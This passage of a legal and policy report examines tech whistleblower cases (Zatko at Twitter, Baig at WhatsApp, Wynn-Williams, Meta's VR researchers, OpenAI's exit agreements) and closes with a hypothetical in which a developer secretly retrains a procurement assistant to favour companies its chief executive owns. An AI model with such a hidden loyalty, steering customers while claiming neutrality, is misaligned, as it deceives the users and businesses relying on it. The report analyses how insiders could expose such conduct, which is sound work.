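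Fortune (2022) reports that Zatko spoke at the hearing for nearly three hours, mostly about weak security infrastructure and a pay scheme that encouraged executives to neglect it, and that he said little that would help Musk in court. Twitter's shareholders were due to vote on the sale the same day, and Zatko later declined to give the committee an opinion on it. Agrawal had refused to attend, saying his testimony could jeopardise the case against Musk, so the senators heard no sworn reply from Twitter.

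## What protected Zatko, and what his disclosures led to

Twitter had already fired Zatko and agreed to pay him about $7 million when his lawyers sent his disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department on July 6, 2022. Federal whistleblower law probably did little for him in the dispute over his job, which he settled privately, as senior executives often do. The law mattered mainly because it limited Twitter's ability to buy his silence.

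### The 168 days between dismissal and complaint

Twitter dismissed Zatko on January 19, 2022, 168 days before he filed with the SEC. He had complained only inside the company by then, so under the *Digital Realty* ruling he almost certainly could not have claimed Dodd-Frank's double back pay for the dismissal.

His lawyer, John Tye, nevertheless told CNN, in an interview that KTVZ republished, that Zatko had filed with the SEC partly to gain federal whistleblower protections. This makes sense for any later retaliation. If Twitter had sued Zatko over the complaint or withheld money it owed him, he could have argued that it was punishing someone who had already reported to the SEC, though he would have faced the same doubt as Haugen about whether the law covers former employees.

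SOX suited his situation better because it also protects internal warnings. However, poor security is not among the subjects it lists, so his regular complaints about unmanaged data and excessive access would not have counted by themselves. His objection in December 2021 that executives were misleading the board's risk committee had a better chance of qualifying. He would have needed to reasonably believe that this was part of a fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, perhaps because misled directors would go on to approve misleading statements to investors. A lawyer could argue that he did, but it is unclear whether Zatko mentioned investors at the time.

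The timing would have helped Zatko, because he was dismissed only weeks after his objection. Twitter would have had to prove that it would have fired him for poor performance anyway. The account he sent the committee after his dismissal is less useful, since Twitter cannot have fired him for a document he had not yet sent, although it may have known he was preparing one.

Zatko's 180-day deadline for filing a SOX complaint with the Labor Department fell on July 18, 2022, 12 days after his disclosures went to the SEC. Those disclosures do not count as a SOX complaint. By then he had little reason to file one, and none has come to light. He could still have filed one, since OSHA doesn't routinely publish complaints and an early settlement may leave no public decision.

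### The settlement of June 2022

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2022 that Twitter and Zatko had reached a confidential settlement that June for about $7 million, after months of mediation over the pay he lost when he was fired. Elon Musk's lawyers soon said the amount was $7.75 million and the date was June 28, eight days before Zatko filed his disclosures.

Under the settlement, Zatko may not speak publicly about his time at Twitter or disparage the company, but he may testify at congressional hearings and make whistleblower complaints to the government. Rule 21F-17 effectively required the exception for complaints to the SEC, because Twitter would have risked a penalty by leaving it out. No equivalent rule protected his complaint to the FTC or his testimony to Congress, so Twitter's written consent in the settlement gave him clearer protection for those than the law did.

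The reported exceptions did not include journalists. The public learned of the allegations anyway, through the copy that a congressional aide gave CNN. Zatko testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September under subpoena, which gave him a further defense against any claim that he had broken the agreement.

Settlements like this normally release the employee's claims over the dismissal, which would explain why there was no SOX case. Such a release would probably have been enforceable even though SOX bars agreements that waive the rights it grants, because courts generally let people give up employment claims that have already arisen.

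The severance payment doesn't show who was right about Zatko's performance. Companies often pay to avoid a lawsuit they expect to win, and an executive's contract may entitle him to money even if he did the job badly. Zatko had already agreed to the severance deal when he filed his complaint, so it is less likely that he used the complaint to get a better deal, though he could still have hoped for an SEC award.

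### What an ordinary engineer would have lacked

Trevor Murray, the UBS strategist, won a $903,300 verdict under SOX but lost it on appeal. Zatko received about eight times that amount within six months, without suing anyone.

Zatko's pay gave him much of this advantage. An executive who loses a large package of salary and shares has a claim big enough to justify months of a lawyer's work. An engineer may have a claim to only a few months' pay, and will usually get a standard severance form with a signing deadline.

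Zatko also negotiated at a good time. In June 2022 Twitter was trying to complete its sale to Musk, who was already questioning its figures, and a public lawsuit by its former head of security would have been very unwelcome. An engineer with the same evidence might have had similar leverage, but only with a lawyer who recognised it. An engineer who knew about only one insecure system could not have described what executives told the board, which was some of Zatko's most damaging information.

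His reputation helped him afterwards as well. He had testified to the Senate about internet security in 1998, as a member of the hacker group L0pht, and had received a Defense Department medal for his earlier work at DARPA. In January 2023, a year after his dismissal, he started at Rapid7, a security company. In August 2024 he announced that he had returned to DARPA as its chief information officer. Security firms value people who find weaknesses, so they may be more willing than most employers to hire whistleblowers. His career is poor evidence of what would happen to someone whom employers knew only from the complaint.

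### What he asked Congress to change

Senator Grassley asked Zatko in writing which whistleblower protections the technology industry needed most. Zatko replied that "piecemeal laws" protect people according to their industry or the kind of wrongdoing they report. He wanted a single law that covered employees and contractors in the public and private sectors, whether or not a company was publicly traded.

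Musk took Twitter private in October 2022. As long as the company had no registered securities and no listed parent, SOX would generally not have protected an employee who repeated Zatko's warnings, even though the FTC order still required the same information security.

As a model, Zatko recommended the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2021, a House bill that would have covered reports about any law or rule the FTC enforces. He picked out these provisions:

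- It banned retaliation over reports to a government body and over reports inside the company.
- It kept information that could identify a whistleblower from public disclosure.
- It stopped employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these retaliation claims out of court.
- It created financial awards, which Zatko thought necessary because people who come forward risk their careers.

The first provision would have helped him most. It would have protected him for warning internally that Twitter was breaking an FTC order, without requiring him to connect those warnings to investors or to contact a regulator before Twitter dismissed him.

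The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The version that Representatives Schakowsky and Trahan introduced in November 2024 also lapsed, seven weeks later, and no later version is known to have become law. Zatko's endorsement gave the bill's supporters a good example, but it does not seem to have won them enough votes.

Zatko's evidence that one-time fines did not change Twitter's priorities is limited, because Twitter agreed to its first FTC penalty, $150 million, four months after he left. But the company was negotiating that settlement while he worked there, so he could see how executives behaved with a large fine approaching. According to his disclosure, Twitter allowed the same misuse of personal data for advertising to happen again during those negotiations. Twitter did not address this allegation when CNN asked about it. Zatko also said that Twitter created a dedicated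 privacy engineering team only after he joined, more than nine years after the 2011 order.

The measures that Zatko said had worked better also included exclusion from a market such as France or California until the company fixed a problem, rules on how its engineers had to work, and press coverage of possible penalties. He said elsewhere in his answers that Twitter mostly put resources into a problem once it had become public and attracted criticism.

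Jon Leibowitz, the former FTC chairman, gave some support to Zatko's suggestion of personal liability. He recalled chief executives coming to his office to beg him not to name them in an order, offering to accept a larger payment or stricter terms for the company instead. An executive named in an FTC order stays bound by it and can be liable for breaking it, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine.

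### Musk, the SEC and Twitter's shareholders

Musk was the quickest to use the complaint. He had already sent Twitter a termination notice in July, and in late August he sent a second, based on Zatko's allegations. In a third, in September, he argued that Twitter had broken the merger agreement by not getting his consent before paying Zatko's settlement.

On September 7 Kathaleen McCormick, the judge in the Delaware case, let Musk add Zatko's allegations to his claims but refused to postpone the October trial. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. In early October Musk offered to go ahead at the original price of $54.20 a share, and he completed the purchase at that price on October 27. The case never reached trial, so the Delaware court did not test Zatko's evidence.

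The SEC had looked at Twitter's spam figures that summer, but apparently not because of Zatko. Carpenter (2022), in *How the Twitter whistleblower's claims could empower the Federal Trade Commission*, says the inquiry followed Twitter's admission that an error made in 2019 had inflated its count of daily users for nearly three years. The SEC ended the inquiry without action. Its letters became public on August 24, a day after Zatko's complaint, so it is easy to connect the inquiry with the complaint.

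By early October 2026, no SEC case based on Zatko's complaint was publicly known, so he had no known basis for an award. The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 over an unrelated matter, his late disclosure of the Twitter shares he bought in early 2022.

Shareholders had little to gain from a lawsuit. Anyone who held Twitter shares until the sale received $54.20 a share, well above the market price when Zatko's complaint appeared. Only investors who had bought at a higher price, or sold before the deal closed, could easily show a loss. A shareholder filed a proposed class action in September 2022 that relied on Zatko's allegations, but no recovery from it is known. Meta's investors had no buyer to compensate them for the fall in the share price, and they were still pursuing their case in 2026.

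### The FTC investigation

Of all the regulators, the FTC had the most direct interest in Zatko's evidence. Former officials told CNN that if the agency found a violation, it could negotiate a third settlement or sue Twitter over the existing orders. Senator Blumenthal urged it to fine the executives responsible. More than four years later, the FTC has not announced a finding or penalty on Zatko's allegations.

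The FTC asked Twitter a great many questions. The company, which became X Corp. after Musk bought it, described them in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). The FTC demand letters it cites as examples date from August 2022 to May 2023. The earliest of these was sent in the month Zatko's complaint became public, at least two months before Musk took control. This suggests that the complaint contributed to the investigation but doesn't prove it, because the FTC had a new order to supervise from May 2022 and would have had questions without the complaint.

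Musk's takeover then gave the FTC further reasons to investigate. Within two weeks, Twitter's chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had all resigned. A partner at Ernst & Young, the firm that was to assess Twitter's compliance, later testified that "the entire internal audit team" had also gone. By November 2022, most of the people responsible for obeying the FTC's order had therefore left. X now cites these departures as proof that it is a different company.

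By mid-2023 X had answered more than 200 requests for information and handed over more than 22,000 documents. Fortune (2023) reports that X counted 16 demand letters, so the 200-plus requests must be separate questions within them. By X's count, the FTC had sent about 15 letters in the two years or so before the 2022 settlement.

One FTC letter, dated December 13, 2022, led to a political dispute. Musk had invited journalists to examine internal messages about content moderation, which they published as the "Twitter Files". In the letter, the FTC demanded the names of all journalists with access to the company's files, and an explanation of how and why they got that access. X argues that FTC staff never gave a privacy-related reason for the demand, and that the real purpose was to intimidate Musk. In March 2023, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that also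 accused the FTC of harassing Musk's company.

Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, answered the committee in February 2024. She wrote that Musk had told staff to give outsiders full access to Twitter's systems, and that longtime security employees had stepped in to limit that access and protect users' data. If so, the FTC had good reason to ask who had seen what, because the order restricts access to users' information. Demanding every journalist's name was still likely to alarm the press. Khan's account also suggests that the order helped employees object to Musk's instruction, because they could cite it as legally binding.

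The FTC's dealings with Ernst & Young are harder to defend. The same partner, David Roque, testified that he felt the agency was trying to influence his assessment before it began, and that it expected him to find deficiencies. The expectation was reasonable, since the FTC had Zatko's detailed description of deficiencies by then. But an assessor is no more independent if the regulator tells him what to find than if he relies on the company's word. Ernst & Young resigned in early 2023.

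That July, X asked the federal court in San Francisco to terminate the order and rein in an investigation that it said had "spiraled out of control". A magistrate judge denied the motion in November 2023.

This was a heavy workload for a small agency. Carpenter notes that the FTC's staff grew from 1,019 to 1,123 between 2005 and 2020, while the output of the American digital economy doubled to $3.3 trillion. A former official who had worked on the Twitter case told the Washington Post that the enforcement division had failed to watch several companies closely after settling with them. Such an agency depends on insiders to tell it where to look, but it still needs enough staff to investigate what they report.

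### X's attempt to end the order

On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC to set aside the 2022 order, or at least to end it by December 31, 2026. Otherwise the order runs until 2042. The FTC may reopen an order if the public interest or a large enough change in the facts or the law requires it. The California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026) commented on the petition in July and called it a request for a pardon.

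X first argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists and everyone responsible for the earlier failures has left. Its new assessor, FTI Consulting, examined the two years to May 2025 and, according to X, found no material breach. X says it achieved this while "rebuilding the Company from the ground up". Zatko had told senators that senior engineers at Twitter thought it might be quicker and cheaper to rebuild the service than to repair it, so a complete rebuild could in principle have fixed the problems he described. But the petition mostly describes changes of owner, staff and policy, and X has redacted much of its account of the security programme.

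X's petition never mentions Zatko, and nothing in it refutes him. FTI's latest assessment covers a period that began 16 months after he left. X says it has never violated "the Order", but it means the 2022 order, and Zatko's evidence concerned the 2011 order.

X also relies on a California appeals court, which ruled in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy had told users that their phone numbers and email addresses would help target advertising. The ruling is a problem for the complaint behind the $150 million settlement, but the court was deciding a private lawsuit under state law, and the state's supreme court has since agreed to review part of the case. The FTC had objected to what Twitter told people when it asked for their details to secure their accounts, and a sentence elsewhere in a long policy may not correct the impression that request gave.

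X puts the cost at nearly $17 million since 2022. EFF, a digital-rights group, called this "a rounding error" compared with the company's $200 billion valuation after its merger with xAI, Musk's AI developer. X replies in effect that the money buys only paperwork, because privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere already require most of the same safeguards. But the European and Californian laws were already in force when, by Zatko's account, Twitter could not delete users' data on request, so someone may still need to check that the company complies.

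Other responses divided partly along political lines. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reported that privacy groups opposed the petition, while a coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supported it. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators pointed out that both Republican commissioners had voted for the order in 2022 and called it an "excellent settlement".

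The present FTC may find X's remaining arguments more persuasive. X says the order lets officials pressure a platform for public debate and takes engineers away from work on artificial intelligence. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC is to review its existing orders and seek to change or end any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC has already set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on such grounds. X's argument is less direct because its order concerns users' data and does not restrict any AI product.

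The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's outputs to serve undisclosed objectives, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A hidden loyalty would fit that description closely. So the agency may become more willing to act on a first deception of this kind, even as it becomes less willing to keep companies under long orders like the one that gave Zatko's complaint much of its legal force.

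X addressed its petition to the two FTC commissioners then in office, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador. Keith (2026), in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, reports that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, rejected the legal limit on the president's power to remove commissioners, and that Meador considers the agency's traditional independence over.

The FTC (2026) took public comments on the petition until July 2 and said the commissioners would then vote. By early October they had announced no decision, so the order remained in force. Swift (2026), in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, expects other large technology companies to ask for the same relief if X succeeds. If an employee then told the FTC that X was misleading users about its security, the agency normally could not seek a civil penalty, because no order would cover the deception.

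## Later insiders at Meta and OpenAI who used the same routes

Zatko settled with Twitter before any court decided whether SOX protects an employee who warns about poor security. Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, has sued over very similar facts. WhatsApp belongs to Meta, a listed company, so SOX applies. In November 2026 a federal judge let his claim go ahead on the fourth version of his complaint.

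### Baig's warnings at WhatsApp

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021 after security jobs at PayPal and Capital One. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, he soon found serious weaknesses through a "red team" exercise, in which a company's own staff attack its systems. He says about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could take it "without detection or audit trail". NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025) lists contact information, IP addresses and profile photos among the data.

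He also alleged that WhatsApp had no inventory of the data it collected, could not say for certain where the data was stored, and did not log which engineers looked at it. By his count, WhatsApp had ten security engineers, while companies of similar size had about 200, and intruders took over some 100,000 accounts a day.

Zatko had said much the same about access, logs and unmanaged data at Twitter. Like him, Baig could point to an FTC order, which Facebook had accepted in 2020 with a $5 billion penalty and which lasts until 2040. Baig says Jonathan Lee, WhatsApp's head of public policy, remarked in a meeting that the company might face the same consequences as "Mudge to Twitter".

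Baig put his concerns to a group of Meta and WhatsApp executives in August and September 2022. Three days after he first raised them, he says, his supervisor told him he was not performing well, although the same supervisor had praised his focus three months earlier. He says later reviews listed his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. If this is accurate, the reviews are much more direct evidence of a link between his complaints and his ratings than most employees get.

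In January 2024, the WhatsApp security executive wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel that the company's central security team had falsified reports. That November he told the SEC that Meta had failed to inform investors about material cybersecurity risks, and he complained to OSHA about retaliation. In December he told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing. Meta fired him less than two months later, in February 2025, according to his account in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

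Zatko went to the SEC only after losing his job. Baig went while he was still employed, so he seems to meet the condition for Dodd-Frank protection. But he asked for reinstatement and ordinary back pay, which are the remedies under SOX.

Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and that several senior engineers independently judged his work below expectations. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" of distorted claims by a dismissed employee. Another spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, said Baig had never been head of security and that his title was software engineering manager, with several directors above him. Bloomberg Government reports that Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer for Baig at the nonprofit Psst.org, sent emails to Bloomberg Law in which Meta employees called him head of security. SOX protects employees of any rank, so his title matters less for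 his legal rights than for judging how much he could have known about what Meta told investors.

OSHA sided with Meta. In a letter that WhatsApp gave to CyberScoop, the agency wrote that Baig's reports probably did not meet the reasonable belief test. Even if they did, it found a link between the reports and his later treatment unlikely, because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour between the two. The agency found those concerns in documents that Baig had supplied.

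WhatsApp has said that the Labor Department dismissed Baig's complaint, while Baig told the court that there was no final decision. Both statements may be accurate, because the dismissal notice, dated April 14, 2025, gave him a right of appeal and so may not have been the Secretary of Labor's final decision. He took the case to federal court in San Francisco on September 8, 2025, more than 180 days after his first complaint.

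### What the judge required of Baig

On March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but allowed Baig to try again. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes it as a case about reporting possible violations of an FTC order, which is not among the six subjects that SOX lists. Baig therefore had to show that he had also reported something on the list.

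He had relied partly on SEC rules, including those on internal accounting controls, the procedures that keep a company's transactions authorised and its books accurate. The judge found that his cybersecurity reports did not relate to such controls, according to Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*. A federal judge in New York had taken a similarly narrow view of accounting controls in 2024, in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds.

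Another set, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks and to report serious incidents promptly. SOX would protect reporting a breach of these rules, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) says the judge found that Baig had not sufficiently alleged that he reported one, and had not set out facts that matched the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud.

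By September his case had fared better. Berg (2026), in *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, reports that the court narrowed the case but found it plausible that his reports of SEC-rule violations were protected. The underlying events were already over when he first sued, so the difference probably lies in how the later versions of his complaint connected his security warnings to Meta's duties to investors.

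In October, Meta challenged a different part of the case and asked for a permanent dismissal, arguing that Baig still had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). This is a difficulty for anyone who reports in secret, because an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

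The judge rejected Meta's argument on November 27. She found it plausible that Meta and three executives knew of, or suspected, Baig's reports that the company had misled investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). Suspicion may therefore be enough for a retaliation claim to proceed, at least at this stage. Baig's letter telling Zuckerberg about the SEC filing looks risky, but it also gave Baig evidence that someone at the top of the company knew.

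The ruling allows Baig's case to continue but does not establish that Meta retaliated. Twenty-one months after his dismissal, he still has to prove his factual claims, and Meta can still win by showing that it would have fired him anyway.

### Wynn-Williams and the order against her book

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, used two of Haugen's routes, the SEC and the Senate. The company dismissed her in 2017, and her severance agreement forbade her to disparage it. The Washington Post reported that she sent the SEC a 78-page complaint in April 2024, alleging that the company had misled investors about its efforts to enter China. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on March 11, 2025.

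Meta took her to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, to halt its distribution as far as she could, and to make no more "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" comments about the company. The order was temporary, pending a full hearing. It did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

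Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, said the decision affirmed that a "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. He overstated the decision, because the arbitrator was enforcing a contract, and a true statement can break a promise not to disparage a company. Meta also described the book as a mix of old reports and false accusations, and said it had fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

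Four weeks after the order, on April 9, she testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. She said that Facebook had built censorship tools to win over the Chinese government and had briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence starting in 2015. She also said the company could identify when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and let advertisers use that information. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed out that it does not operate its services in China. Years earlier, it had denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state.

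Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 each time she mentioned the company in public. Meta answered that the sum applied to each material breach of an agreement she had signed voluntarily. The company said she had not had to pay anything as of September 2025.

No court or agency is known to have ruled on whether the law protected her SEC complaint or her testimony. Rule 21F-17 would stop Meta from using the agreement to impede her contact with the SEC, but a book is a disclosure to the public, like the Boeing auditors' disclosures to a newspaper. SOX was little help against the arbitration itself, because its ban on advance arbitration agreements covers an employee's retaliation claim, and Meta was claiming breach of contract.

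Meta's legal action against Wynn-Williams makes Facebook's restraint towards Haugen look less like a settled policy. Haugen had resigned, and by her lawyer's account her confidentiality agreement had an exception for the SEC and Congress. Wynn-Williams had signed a promise that let Meta get an order within a day, without proving in open court that anything she wrote was false.

### The virtual-reality researchers

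In 2025 two current and two former Meta employees, represented by Whistleblower Aid, gave Congress documents on virtual-reality research that Meta's lawyers had allegedly screened and edited. Only the two former employees testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 9: Jason Sattizahn, who had researched virtual reality at Meta until 2024, and Cayce Savage, who had led its research on young users of the technology.

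In Sattizahn's main example, a mother interviewed at her home in Germany told the researchers that she did not let her sons talk to strangers through Meta's headsets. Her teenage son then said that adults had several times sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, his boss ordered the team to delete the recording and all written notes of what the teenager had said. The Washington Post found that the resulting internal report described German families' general fear of grooming but left out the teenager's account.

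Meta replied that privacy rules require a company to delete information about children under 13 if it has no verifiable parental consent. This could justify deleting details about the younger brother, but it is a weaker reason for omitting the incident altogether. The researchers could have recorded it without identifying anyone, and they could have asked the boy's mother, who was in the room, for consent.

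Savage told the senators that Meta knew many underage children used its virtual-reality products, and that researchers could not freely investigate how many there were or what happened to them. Stone called the allegations "nonsense" and said that Meta had never had a blanket ban on research with young people. The researchers had described narrower restrictions, saying that lawyers steered them away from particular questions and advised them to avoid words such as "illegal" in their reports.

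A ruling in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers gave this account some indirect support in October 2025. Judge Yvonne Williams held that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain messages about lawyers' advice to researchers. The messages suggested that lawyers had told researchers to remove or block findings to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling concerned evidence and did not address the legal position of Sattizahn or his colleagues, and no ruling on that is known.

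The two current employees' protection under SOX would be uncertain, because they would have had to connect the missing research to a fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Staying out of public view may have protected them better than the law did. This worked because former colleagues could speak publicly about the same documents.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, employees complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

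Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, risking equity that the *New York Times* valued at about $1.7 million. The threat was much larger than most companies can make, because fast-growing private companies give employees so much of their pay in shares that they cannot easily sell.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to do so and bore his signature, though this does not prove that he had read them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

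In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over such risks and to set up a way to report the risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts.

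Whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman on July 1, 2024, following a formal complaint. Senator Grassley's office released the letter. They said OpenAI's agreements had:

- barred staff from disparaging the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

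They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every such agreement, tell current and former staff of their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement.

The complaint was well suited to the SEC because Rule 21F-17 covers the wording of an agreement. The whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had enforced an agreement or misled any investor. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. So OpenAI's staff could use the rule even though SOX generally did not cover their employer.

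OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This reply addressed the first complaint better than the other two. Even if a policy allows employees to speak to the government, those who signed a contract requiring the company's consent may not know which document prevails. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, so outsiders can check what staff are told.

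The SEC is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. The employees still got much of what they wanted, mostly because of press coverage in May, before their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman.

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. His claim resembles Zatko's and Baig's, but it concerns the models themselves. An engineer who can copy a model without permission cannot necessarily alter the version that customers use, so his testimony does not show that anyone could have planted a hidden loyalty in it.

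### How the cases compare

Haugen and Zatko both did better than most of these later insiders. Facebook is not known to have sued Haugen, and Zatko got a large settlement. No court or agency is known to have made a final decision in any of the cases that the law protected the person who came forward.

| Insider | Employment status when reporting | Recipient | Company's response | Ruling on protection |
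|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Employed when she first spoke to the press; had left before she testified | *Wall Street Journal*, SEC, Congress, five state attorneys general | Called the documents stolen; no known lawsuit against her | None known |
| Peiter Zatko, Twitter | Employed when he warned executives; dismissed before he went to regulators | Executives, SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Congress | Dismissed him, citing poor performance; paid a settlement of about $7 million | None known |
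| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp | Employed | Managers, Zuckerberg, SEC, OSHA | Dismissed him, citing poor performance; denies retaliation | OSHA dismissed his complaint; a federal judge let his SOX claim proceed in November 2026 |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook | Dismissed in 2017, years earlier | SEC, Senate, the public through her book | Obtained an arbitration order against promoting the book; denied her claims | None known on her SEC complaint or testimony; the arbitrator provisionally enforced her severance agreement |
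| Jason Sattizahn and colleagues, Meta | Two current and two former employees | Congress, *Washington Post* | Denied suppressing research | None known |
| OpenAI whistleblowers | Not public | SEC, with the letter also reaching Congress | Dropped most non-disparagement terms; published its policy on raising concerns | None known |

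## What the cases predict for an employee who exposes a hidden model loyalty

Suppose an engineer works on an assistant like the one imagined earlier, which businesses use to compare suppliers' bids. Her employer promises customers that the assistant judges bids only on price, quality and delivery. While removing duplicates from the post-training data, which twelve people can open, she notices that someone has rewritten 3,000 examples. In each one, two bids are close, and the assistant now recommends a freight company or a cloud-hosting company that the chief executive also owns. The edit history names the manager who made the change. In a chat thread, the manager tells a colleague that the chief executive asked for the change and that the sales team doesn't need to know.

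No AI developer is publicly known to have done this. But Haugen, Zatko and the later insiders each faced part of the engineer's problem, so their cases give some idea of how hers would go.

### Which AI developers are listed companies

The engineer's protection under SOX depends on who employs her. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were already listed before 2026, and two more large developers came within the law that year. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February, according to Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026), and went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The other was Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq, according to the same CBS report.

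SOX covers the subsidiaries in a listed company's consolidated accounts, so it should now protect xAI's engineers. It should also protect X's employees, who lost that protection when Musk took Twitter private in 2022.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although SpaceX, which by then included xAI, had listed five months earlier.

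OpenAI is the main exception. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that it filed confidentially for a share sale in June, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's listing in 2027 at the earliest. A confidential draft does not bring a company under section 806, which applies once the company has registered securities or must file public reports.

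An engineer at OpenAI could try to claim SOX protection through the company's work for listed customers. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. But a federal court in Pennsylvania soon refused to extend that protection to a contractor's employee who said his employer was cheating its listed client. An engineer who reported that an assistant was misleading the company's business customers would face the same objection.

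Dodd-Frank looks more useful to an engineer at a private developer because its ban on retaliation also covers unlisted companies. Such a developer can commit securities fraud against investors who buy its shares, and an engineer who reports this to the SEC before her employer punishes her should qualify for protection. She could also use California's broader whistleblower law if she worked there.

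### Applying Haugen's method

Haugen's lawyers matched public statements with internal records that contradicted them. The engineer can do this well, because the company's promise to judge bids only on price, quality and delivery is a statement of fact that the rewritten examples contradict. If the company had promised only to strive for fair recommendations, her claim would be much weaker, like that of the investors who sued over Facebook's ranking.

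If the company had never described how the assistant chooses, the engineer might have no securities fraud to report. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company said misleading. The engineer should therefore collect sales brochures, investor presentations and interviews as carefully as evidence about the model.

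A recent share sale by the company would help the employee, because investors who bought in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Haugen's complaints came nine years after Facebook's share sale and mostly concerned later statements, for which intent was one of the hardest things to prove. Anthropic and SpaceX both published registration statements in 2026, so an engineer at either company could check what it had told investors about its models.

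A developer might argue in its defence that it had warned investors. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. But in a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as merely possible when it has already happened. A general warning about unpredictable behaviour would be a particularly weak defence if the chief executive had ordered the model's preference.

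The engineer would still have to explain why investors would care. Her best argument is probably that the chief executive used the company's product to enrich himself. Listed companies must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. A lawyer could dispute whether retraining a model counts as a transaction, especially if the chief executive's other firms paid nothing for it. But for SOX to protect her report, the engineer would only need to have reasonably believed that the company broke this rule.

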